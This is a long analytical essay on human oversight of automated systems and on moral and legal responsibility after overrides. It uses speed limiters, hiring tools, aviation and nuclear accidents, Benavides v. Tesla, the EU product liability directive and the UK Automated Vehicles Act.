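In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security, making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the algorithm.

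The criticism applies to parts of Article 14. Enabling a recruiter to remain aware of automation bias does not ensure she will resist it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also explains that monitoring is the part of a supervisor's job that people find hardest to keep doing well, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar.

A defender of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of its requirements. The provider of a hiring tool also has to meet standards for its data, and it can't excuse a biased tool by saying that a recruiter checks it. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so evidence that recruiters miss most of a tool's errors is evidence that the provider or the employer has not complied. The powers to override and stop are also useful without constant vigilance. For example, if an applicant phones to say that the tool has confused her with someone else,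 a person with the power to override it can quickly correct the mistake.

This reply succeeds only if authorities test whether oversight works. If they accept an appointed overseer and a stop button as proof, Green's objection still applies. His proposal is compatible with Article 14, and trials before deployment would be a good way to show that a system's overseers can do their job.

Setting an agenda in advance, as Baum and colleagues propose for AI agents, could also help. For example, an employer could require the tool to refer every applicant with a long career break to a recruiter. She would then examine a few difficult cases carefully instead of glancing at every application. This helps only with problems the employer has foreseen, so the recruiter still needs the power to stop the tool when something else goes wrong.

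### Checking that the power exists

An inspector can start by checking whether the overseer has enough time to intervene. A recruiter who has to review 200 applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, even without breaks. If a careful review takes ten minutes, she can't give most applicants one, even if the employer's policy requires it. For a crane, the inspector should measure how long it takes to reach a safe state after the overseer notices a danger, and compare this with how long the danger takes to injure someone.

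The overseer also needs enough information to disagree with the system for good reasons. If she sees only its score, she can either accept it or guess. She should have the applicant's file, the main factors behind the recommendation and a description of the system's known weaknesses. The inspector can give her a few cases and ask what would persuade her to override each one.

Formal authority to stop a system may be worth little if people suffer for using it. The inspector should ask what happened the last time somebody stopped the system, and whether the employer counts overrides against a recruiter's performance. It is a bad sign if an overseer says she would phone her manager before pressing the stop button in an emergency. If nobody has overridden the system in a year, the system may be very accurate, or the staff may have stopped checking it.

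**Rehearsal** helps to distinguish between these explanations. The deployer can mix recommendations it knows to be wrong with others it knows to be right, and count how many of each the overseer reverses. It must remove these test cases before they affect a real applicant. Teams should also practise stopping the system, including at night, without a network connection and when the usual expert is on holiday. They should practise restarting it too, because people may hesitate to stop a system they don't know how to restart.

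Records should show each recommendation, what the overseer did and why, and how the case turned out. Reviewers should sample cases in which she agreed with the system as well as those in which she overrode it. After a stop, the records should also show who pressed the button, how long the system took to reach a safe state and who allowed it to restart.

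## Judging who is morally responsible after an override

A log of who overrode a system and when isn't enough to determine who deserves blame. Suppose a driver overrides her car's speed limiter and hits a cyclist. She made the last decision before the crash, but if the limiter had misread signs all morning, she may have had reason to think it was wrong again. An investigator has to consider what each person could control and could have known, including people who weren't at the scene.

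The table applies these questions to a car with a speed limiter. "Rightly" and "wrongly" refer to what should have happened given the facts. If a driver speeds to hospital with a passenger who has only fainted, she overrides the limiter wrongly in this sense, though she may not deserve blame.

| What happens | Who had control? | Who knew, or should have known? | Who chose the arrangement? | Who owes an explanation? |
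|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard prevails rightly: a fixed limiter holds a late driver to 30 km/h past a school | The designers, over the top speed; the driver, over everything else | The driver, who saw the sign | The legislature that required a fixed limit | The legislature, if she asks why she had no choice |
| The safeguard prevails wrongly: a fixed limiter misreads a sign and slows a car to 50 km/h on a motorway, and a lorry hits it | The designers | The manufacturer, if tests had shown such errors | The legislature, and the manufacturer that designed the limiter | Both, to everyone in the crash |
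| The operator prevails rightly: a driver presses through the limiter because her passenger is bleeding heavily | The driver | The driver, who could see the injury | The legislature that kept the override | The driver, to anyone she endangered |
| The operator prevails wrongly: a late driver presses through the limiter and hits a cyclist | The driver | The driver, unless false readings had misled her | The legislature that kept the override | The driver; also the manufacturer, if false readings had taught her to ignore the limiter |
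| The operator fails to override a faulty safeguard: an overridable limiter slows a car on a motorway, the driver does nothing, and a lorry hits it | The designers, and the driver if she had time to react | The manufacturer, about the fault; the driver, if she could tell that the reading was wrong | The legislature and the manufacturer | The manufacturer; also the driver, if she could have prevented the crash |

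The people who control what a system does are often not the people who know the circumstances. When a fixed limiter slows a car on a motorway, its designers have set the speed, but only the driver can see the lorry behind her.

### Three senses of responsibility

Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of "responsible" with the example of Herbert, an executive who has the final say over hiring at his company. Herbert interviews the applicants and offers the job to Abigail. April, whom he rejected, complains that he turned her down because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds him responsible for discrimination. The panel could mean any of these:

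- *Accountability*: Herbert deserves blame, because he knew what he was doing, had control over it and has no excuse.
- *Answerability*: Herbert is the person who is in a position to explain or justify the decision.
- *Attributability*: The rejection reflects Herbert's own values, so it reveals something about his character.

A person can be responsible in some of these senses but not others. A driver who overrides a speed limiter to save a bleeding passenger is answerable for her speed, and the act reflects her concern for him, but she deserves no blame if speeding was justified.

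In another version of the story, Herbert follows the advice of an accredited hiring tool. He has good reason to trust it, but it is biased against Black women and doesn't explain its recommendations. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses. He didn't know that he was discriminating, he can't explain why the tool rejected April, and the decision doesn't reflect any prejudice of his own.

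### When the operator could not override

An operator who can't override a safeguard is usually not to blame for what happens at the moment it fails. The Qantas captain, for instance, was not to blame while his control stick had no effect.

But the operator may have made earlier choices that contributed to the harm. Suppose a driver's fixed limiter has slowed her to 50 km/h at the same motorway junction on three previous days. She could have had it repaired or taken another road. If it slows her there again and a lorry hits her, she is partly to blame, even though she could do nothing in the last few seconds. Similarly, Herbert is excused only if he had good reason to trust the tool. If he had heard that it kept rejecting Black women and still used it, he would be to blame for relying on it, even if company policy forbade him to override it.

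An earlier choice counts against an operator only if she should have recognised the danger at the time and had a reasonable alternative. If a van driver reported the faulty limiter and his manager told him to keep driving, the driver has a much better excuse than the manager. The operator may also have had other ways to reduce the harm. For example, a driver who can't speed up can still switch on her hazard lights and move to the hard shoulder.

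Being unable to do otherwise also doesn't excuse a person if it made no difference to what they did. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which a neuroscientist is ready to make someone perform an act but never has to intervene, because the person does it anyway. Kiener holds the person responsible, since the neuroscientist guaranteed the act but did not cause it. The same could apply to a recruiter whose hiring tool would block any offer to a certain applicant. If he rejects her out of prejudice before he sees the tool's result, he is still to blame for rejecting her for that reason, even though he could not have hired her.

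### When the operator did override

The opposite claim is that an override transfers all responsibility to the operator. This is most plausible when a driver who is running late has an accurate speed limiter, plenty of time to decide and a clear view of the road, and deliberately overrides the limiter.

The claim is weaker if the safeguard often gives false alarms. Suppose a speed limiter often misreads signs, and a driver has got used to overriding it. Out of habit, she overrides it outside a school, where it has read the sign correctly. She should have looked for the sign, but the manufacturer helped to create the habit.

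Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the nearest operator for failures the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A valve opened to relieve the pressure but then stuck open, so more cooling water drained away. Some of the backup supply could not get through because a worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from a tank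 that stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they overrode the automatic safety system and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

The operators wrongly overrode the safeguard. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But the designers had given the operators misleading information, and the managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters and had cut corners on testing valves. The commission also recommended more attention to how people and machines interact. Shutting off the pumps was wrong for the state of the reactor, but it was reasonable given the readings the operators had.

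Time pressure and confusing alarms can also reduce an operator's blame. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the wings stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through his own stick what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

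American news reports focused on the pilots, although the French investigators had also listed the system's feedback among the causes. Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots encourages this focus. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if a crash results from how the two interact, only the pilot can be found at fault.

Elish's examples are good evidence that an override does not transfer all responsibility, but they don't show that the operators were blameless. She accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Because she chose the accidents to illustrate a pattern, they can't show how common that pattern is.

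Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a particular incorrect sequence of commands, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting it had not, so the technician gave another. Reporters blamed the computer. She points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, a newspaper headline blamed human error within two weeks. Investigators therefore have reason to be wary of early verdicts.

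### When the operator should have stepped in

An operator can also be responsible for failing to override. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software misclassified her. The car was a modified Volvo whose own automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time, but that braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but a video shows her looking down until just before the impact. Some reports suggested she had been streaming a television programme. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might file charges against the driver.

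If the safety driver was watching television, she neglected her one task, and this was within her control. But Uber chose to make a person watch a machine for hours and then react within seconds, which people do badly. This difficulty was already known, since Google had changed its programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve this handover problem. Kozlovski adds that a company can't satisfy the tracing condition just by declaring the safety driver responsible. She must also have suitable training, and the system must make it feasible for her to act.

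The driver whose overridable limiter slows her on the motorway has a simpler task. She can feel the car losing speed, has several seconds to react and only has to press the accelerator harder. If she knew that pressing harder would override the limiter but was reading a message, she shares the blame for the crash. If nobody had told her, most of the blame belongs to the manufacturer.

### Who answers for a fixed limit

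If a fixed limiter causes a crash, the driver can say she had no control, and the engineers can say they did not foresee it. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a situation where nobody has both the control and the knowledge that blame requires.

A fixed limit is a poor example of such a gap, because somebody decided to leave out the override. The legislature and the manufacturer knew that drivers could not correct the limiter's errors, so they had a stronger duty to find out how often it would err. Kiener lists similar duties for everyone who works on automated vehicles. Engineers should build in redundancy, testers should try unusual conditions, regulators should keep their standards up to date, and executives should not let commercial goals compromise safety.

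Tracing can still fail if the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility belong to different people. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that this split makes accidents much more likely. For example, the engineers may know how often the camera misreads signs, while the legislators who require the limiter assume the camera is accurate. That would not excuse either group, because the legislators should have asked about errors and the manufacturer should have told them.

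Kiener thinks the usual problem with AI is an abundance of responsibility. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Kiener holds Carol and Dan each fully answerable for it. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, in which a bigger slice for one person leaves less for the others. He treats this as a separate question from how courts may have to divide compensation.

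This abundance creates a practical difficulty, because a victim can't question dozens of engineers, testers and officials, and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to approach those with the greatest responsibility first. He also thinks that someone suitably placed can volunteer to answer. A later book, Kiener (2025), develops this idea of "taking responsibility" further. After a limiter fails, the manufacturer is usually the best place to start, because it has the test results and can question its own engineers.

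### Answering without being at fault

Sometimes an investigation finds that everybody took proper care. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think badly of the driver if he said it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

Kiener explains this by arguing that the driver is *strictly morally answerable*. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. "Strictly" means that they need not be at fault. The driver owes the child's parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Under strict legal liability, someone may have to pay compensation however careful they were, whereas the lorry driver can avert blame by showing that he was careful.

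Kiener bases his argument on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to act on persists as a reason to do the next best thing. If a father had a reason to take his children to the beach today but didn't, he now has a reason to take them tomorrow or apologise. The lorry driver can no longer act on his reason to keep the child safe, so he has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

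*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* applies strict moral answerability to people who direct AI agents. Suppose the head of a research group gives her secretary agent sensible rules and checks its work regularly, but it leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody could have predicted. Baum and colleagues hold that she is answerable for the leak, although she deserves no blame. If the agent failed to follow her rules because of a flaw in its design, the provider is answerable too.

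The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which they lack when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes an opportunity at the moment of action from an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The group leader could not have stopped that leak, but she could guard against leaks whenever she set or revised the rules. Shoemaker could answer that she is then responsible for her precautions but not for the leak. This may make little difference in practice, because the draft's author would mostly want to ask about her precautions.

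A person can answer for an override in several ways. Suppose a driver overrides her car's speed limiter to take an injured passenger to hospital, and a cyclist is hurt. She could *justify* her speed by showing that it was the right decision, or *excuse* it by showing that anyone would have misjudged the passenger's injury as she did. She could also *deny* causing the harm, for example because the cyclist had fallen before she arrived. If she has no adequate reply, she may deserve blame, and she should at least acknowledge what she did and apologise.

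On this account, Herbert probably owes April an answer even when he relies on the opaque tool, because he contributed to her rejection and his role obliged him to guard against discrimination. He can explain why he trusted the tool and what he checked, and April is entitled to hear that, though Kozlovski thinks he can't answer because he doesn't know why the tool rejected her. The company or the tool's provider should explain the rest.

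### Luck and the appearance of control

Strict answerability may seem to make responsibility depend on luck. If two lorry drivers take equal care on the same road and one hits and kills a child, only that driver has a death to answer for. Baum and colleagues accept that their account redistributes moral luck without abolishing it. They argue that accepting some luck is part of having a role, and that bad luck alone does not put anyone at fault. This reply is reasonable as long as the unlucky person owes only an explanation, but it would be much less convincing if having to answer led automatically to punishment.

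Another objection is that written rules and inspection records can create an illusion of control. A company could appoint an overseer, have her sign a weekly report and call her answerable, although she never had time to read the system's decisions. She could then become the moral crumple zone Elish describes. Baum and colleagues call such empty procedures oversight theatre, and say their framework makes the illusion easier to identify but can't prevent it.

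They hold the overseer answerable even without fault because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. But if she could not change the rules, refuse the workload or stop the system, she had little or no such opportunity. In that case, the managers who gave her the role without those powers should answer for the result.

### Credit for compelled compliance

If a fixed limiter holds a driver to 30 km/h while she presses the accelerator, she deserves no credit for complying, because her compliance is not attributable to her. John likewise deserves no credit for stopping at the wreck when his car left him no choice, though he would deserve some if he then helped willingly.

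People can deserve credit for restraint even when they could not have acted otherwise. Suppose another driver slows to 30 because she sees children, and her limiter never intervenes. She could not have gone faster, but her restraint was her own because the limiter was only a backup, like the neuroscientist in Frankfurt's thought experiment. The car's log would show that the limiter did nothing, but not whether she cared about the children or just knew that pressing the accelerator harder was useless.

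People can also deserve credit for accepting a restraint in advance, as when a driver chooses a stricter setting because she knows she tends to speed. If a court ordered the limiter, the driver can't claim credit for choosing it, but may deserve some for not borrowing another car to avoid it.

This matters when someone gives out rewards. If an employer pays a bonus for obeying speed limits in vans with fixed limiters, it is mostly paying drivers for what the limiter does. A bonus for leaving cyclists enough room would reward something the drivers still control. However, the drivers' loss of credit is a weak objection to the limiter, because pedestrians are just as safe whoever deserves the praise.

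### Questions for an investigator

An investigator should establish the facts before deciding on blame, and can ask these questions in order:

1. **What happened?** What did the operator and the system each do, when, and what harm followed? Secure the logs before anyone names a culprit.
2. **Who was right?** Should the safeguard or the operator have prevailed, given the facts as they are now known?
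3. **What could the operator tell at the time?** Reconstruct the displays, the alarms and any earlier false readings, and leave out facts that emerged only later.
4. **What could the operator have done?** Did she have an override, know how to use it and have time to do so? If not, what else could she have tried?
5. **Which earlier choices mattered?** Did she rely on a system she knew to be faulty, and did she have a reasonable alternative?
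6. **Who created the situation?** Who designed, required, approved and maintained the arrangement, and what did they know about its failures?
7. **Who owes an explanation, and to whom?** Include people who were not at fault but contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against.
8. **Does anyone deserve blame?** Decide this only after hearing their answers, and don't reduce one person's blame just because somebody else was also at fault.

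## Judging who is legally liable after an override

A driver who overrides her car's speed limiter and injures a cyclist may face prosecution and a lawsuit, and the cyclist may also sue the manufacturer. Each case raises different legal questions, all of them separate from the moral question of who owes the cyclist an explanation.

In a *criminal or traffic case*, the state has to prove that the driver committed an offence. In a *negligence* claim, the cyclist has to prove that someone injured him by failing to take reasonable care. He could bring this claim against the driver, an employer who told her to ignore the limiter, or the manufacturer. In a *product liability* claim, he has to prove that a defect in the car caused his injury. Where this liability is strict, the claim depends on how safe the product was.

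The result of one case doesn't settle the others. A driver can be guilty of speeding in a car that was also defective.

### Why an override is no defence to speeding

A driver with speed assistance still steers, accelerates and brakes. Speeding is usually a strict-liability offence, so the prosecutor needs to prove only her speed and the legal limit. The EU requires manufacturers to let her exceed the prompted speed, but this doesn't change the speed limit.

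A wrong speed-limit reading doesn't excuse the driver. If the car displays 70 where the limit is 50 and she follows it, she is still speeding, though a court might reduce the penalty.

Overriding the speed limiter can strengthen the case against the driver. If the car's records show that engine power dropped at 50 km/h and she then pressed the accelerator harder, she probably knew she was exceeding the limit. This adds little to a speeding charge but could matter if the prosecutor alleges dangerous driving. The records don't show her reason, so if she was taking an injured passenger to hospital, she would need other evidence, such as his medical records, to support a defence of necessity.

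### The evidence an investigator needs

A car's speed alone doesn't show whether the driver's foot or the cruise control was responsible for it. To determine which, an investigator needs several kinds of record, each of which leaves some questions unanswered.

| What to establish | Useful records | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who commanded the speed | Pedal positions and the system's own commands, with matching times | Why the driver pressed the pedal |
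| Which warning she got | The time, type and length of each alert | Whether she noticed and understood it |
| Whether she could override | The limiter's status and its response to the pedal | Whether she knew how |
| What the car detected | The speed limit reading, map date and software version | Whether a better system would have read the sign correctly |

The investigator should also preserve the records by securing the car and asking the manufacturer in writing to keep any data on its servers. Otherwise, a garage may replace the damaged computer, an insurer may scrap the car, or an update may change the software before anyone tests it.

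### Benavides v. Tesla

The main American case on these questions arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was severely injured.

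Claims Journal (2025) reported during the trial that data from the car showed McGee had overridden the adaptive cruise control by pressing the accelerator, reaching 17 mph over the limit. Tesla (2025) said in its post-trial motion that he had been overriding it for at least the last 20 seconds, with his hands on the wheel. In the last 75 seconds he received one audible alert and four visual warnings, including one that the cruise control would not brake while his foot was on the accelerator.

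The override established that McGee controlled the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that other parts of the system were defective:

- Tesla should have used geofencing to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.
- The car checked whether McGee's hands were on the wheel but had no camera to check whether he was watching the road. It had previously locked him out of Autopilot for taking his hands off.
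- The car detected the parked Tahoe but neither braked nor warned him about it.

They also claimed that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about Autopilot's limits.

Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said that of the more than 70 car models with driver assistance in 2019, only one restricted it by geofencing and only four monitored drivers with a camera. It also argued that no car of that year could have avoided the collision at his speed, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps other crashes. McGee had never read the manual, and he admitted that he would have stopped if he had been paying attention.

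Florida courts use two tests for a design defect: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Tesla's argument is strongest on braking, since it is hard to call a car defective for lacking something no manufacturer could yet build. It is weaker on driver monitoring, because the four models with cameras show that an alternative existed. McGee's hands were on the wheel while his eyes were on the floor, so a sensor that checked only his hands could not detect that he was looking away. But he had already ignored several warnings and might have ignored one from a camera too.

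The judge let the main defect claims go to trial, in an opinion discussed in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). It assigned the other 67 per cent to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

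Tesla's 33% share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies total losses of about $130 million. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee's fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds but not the punitive damages.

Even after this verdict, drivers who override a system may still be unable to make its manufacturer pay. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that the victims were bystanders. If McGee had been the one injured, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, the jury found Tesla not to blame.

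The parties also fought over the car's crash data, which Tesla repeatedly denied having until the plaintiffs' forensic expert recovered it, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla called this an honest mistake. In its motion, it adds that the judge found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, but that their lawyers still told the jury Tesla had acted as if it knew it was guilty. Tesla believes this influenced the verdict. If so, losing track of data can hurt a manufacturer at trial even when the data is later found and supports its account of what the driver did.

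Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where Benavides's estate and Angulo argued in September that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). As of 9 November, the appeal was still pending and Tesla was again blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

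Even if the finding of fault stands, Tesla could pay less. It argued after the trial that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation the defendant itself owes, or about $129 million here. If the cap were three times the plaintiffs' total losses, it would be about $390 million and would not affect the award.

### When the safeguard was wrong

McGee was wrong to override the cruise control. In other cases the operator is right but the safeguard prevails, as in the earlier example where a fixed limiter misreads a motorway sign and a lorry hits the slowed car. In the European Union, the injured driver's claim against the manufacturer may come under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). As corrected in May 2026, the directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The previous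 directive still applies to older products, so it will govern claims about most cars on the road for years.

Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. This helps the driver, but it does not make every misread sign a defect. The manufacturer could point out that speed assistance can pass the EU's approval test even if it shows the wrong limit for up to 10 per cent of the distance. The driver could reply that legislators chose that standard for systems that drivers can override.

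A warning in the manual that the limiter may misread signs affects what she was entitled to expect. But the manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, and a warning is of little use to a driver who can't override the limiter.

**Software updates** can make a manufacturer liable for defects that appear after the sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update in the car's third year makes the limiter misread signs, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by proving that the limiter worked when the car was new.

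An out-of-date map is a harder case, because EU rules let manufacturers charge for map updates after seven years, and the directive's articles don't cover what happens if the owner declines to pay. Releasing better software later doesn't by itself prove that the old version was defective.

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, but EU rules require speed assistance to remain reliable for 14 years. Someone injured in the twelfth year would usually need another basis for a claim, such as negligence under national law.

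Of the directive's changes, **disclosure of evidence** may help claimants most. If the driver presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present technical data in an understandable form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The plaintiffs in Benavides relied on their own expert to recover the data. A manufacturer that wrongly denied having such data would risk this presumption under the directive, which makes no exception for honest mistakes.

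Courts must also presume a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A patient could probably use this rule if an insulin pump lacked the stop control that Article 14 of the AI Act will require. The directive would rarely help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data.

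### When the car is driving itself

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for self-driving cars, which must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling them or watching the road to intervene immediately if needed. Speed assistance doesn't meet this test, nor does a system like Autopilot, which relies on the driver's attention.

Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, such as its manufacturer or software developer, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the government can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Because an authorisation may cover every vehicle of the same type, an offence for which a human driver would be fined could take a whole model off the market.

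The *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), she is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. This immunity also covers the consequences of what the car did just before she took over, as long as she then drives as a careful and competent driver would. If she takes control in order to speed, she is responsible for her own driving.

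Despite the immunity, she can still commit an offence by being drunk, leaving the car parked illegally or failing to pay a toll. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

A *transition demand* is a signal telling the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. If the car gives her 10 seconds and runs a red light after 6, she is immune. If it runs a red light after 15 seconds, while she is still reading a message, she may be guilty even though she never touched the controls. This does not apply if the car did not meet the requirement to deal safely with her failure to respond. The government must require a transition period long enough for users to prepare and take over, and a demand that people with disabilities can perceive.

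To claim immunity, an accused driver has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The company will probably have the best evidence of both. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share data, and it mentions public authorities and insurers, but not accused drivers, as possible recipients. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that proof of who was in control will be fundamental to insurance claims. Clinch and Chamberlayne say in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that the draft safety principles do not expressly address data collection. The detailed rules should give an accused driver access to the records needed for her defence.

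No one could yet use this immunity in October 2026. The rules for authorising vehicles were not in force in June, and the government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves the safety principles. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* said officials still had to analyse responses to the draft and expected to consult on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year. The government aims to complete the framework in 2027 (Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*). The framework's rules on permits for automated passenger services already took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

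### One crash under three designs

Suppose Anna is late and drives at 70 km/h on a street where the limit is 50. Ben, a cyclist, pulls out 35 metres ahead of her. She takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h she would have stopped in about 28 metres. At 70 she needs about 46, so she hits Ben at more than 45 km/h.

Anna is guilty of speeding whatever safeguard the car has, and Ben can sue her for negligence. His claim against the manufacturer depends on the design. The example assumes that the car is new enough for the 2024 directive to apply and that EU law has changed to allow a fixed limiter.

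| Design | What the car did | Likely defendants | What Ben must prove against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Detected the limit and sounded for five seconds | Anna | The warning was too weak, and a better one would have slowed her |
| Overridable limit | Detected the limit and cut power until she pressed harder | Anna; the manufacturer if the limiter was often wrong | False readings had taught her to press through, and this caused the crash |
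| Fixed limit | Missed the sign and let her reach 70 | Anna and the manufacturer | The failure was a defect, and a working limiter would have held her at 50 |

If the system gives a **warning only**, the manufacturer can show that the warning met EU rules. This defence could still fail, because people may be entitled to expect more safety than the rules require. But Anna was late and probably knew the limit, so Ben would struggle to prove that a longer sound would have made her slow down.

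With an **overridable limit**, the pedal record is strong evidence against Anna. Ben might argue that the override itself was the defect. The manufacturer could answer that EU law required the override, and the directive excuses a defect that results from complying with the law. Ben would do better to ask for records of earlier journeys, which would support his claim if they showed that the car had misread 30 signs that month and Anna had overridden the limit each time.

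A working **fixed limit** would have prevented the collision, so in this version of the crash something must have been faulty. The investigator has to find out why the car missed the sign. If the manufacturer's map was out of date or an update had damaged the camera software, Ben has a strong claim. A legal requirement to leave out the override would not excuse the manufacturer, because the missing override didn't cause this crash.

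Which law applies also affects how much the manufacturer pays. Suppose Ben's losses are €900,000, the limiter was defective and Anna is two-thirds to blame. If the compensation were divided as in Benavides, the manufacturer would owe him €300,000. Under the directive, Anna's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, so Ben can claim the full €900,000 from it. The manufacturer may then be able to recover part of that from Anna under national law. If Ben was partly at fault, for example because he was riding without lights, the court may reduce his compensation.

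### How liability may influence design

A manufacturer deciding whether to include an override will consider the harm it would have to pay for, which may be less than the total harm. Considering only the harm it pays for can lead to a different choice than considering the total, as the earlier invented example of 100 attempted overrides shows. In that example, a wrongful block did four times as much harm as a wrongful override. Suppose the manufacturer pays for all the harm when its safeguard wrongly blocks someone, but for a third when an operator wrongly overrides the safeguard.

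| Arrangement | Total harm | Harm the manufacturer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 40 | 40 |
| Free override | 90 | 30 |
| Screened override | 31 | 13 |

Of the first two options, the free override would cost the manufacturer less but do more than twice as much harm. The screened override costs the manufacturer the least of all and also does the least harm, so liability can encourage a good design.

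Large punitive damages could change the calculation. Tesla owes $243 million for losses that the jury valued at about $130 million, nearly twice the harm. If manufacturers paid at that rate for every wrongful override, the free override in the example would cost about 168 units, and even a fixed limit would be much cheaper. One verdict doesn't establish such a rate, but the Eleventh Circuit's decision on punitive damages could influence designers more than the division of fault between Tesla and McGee.

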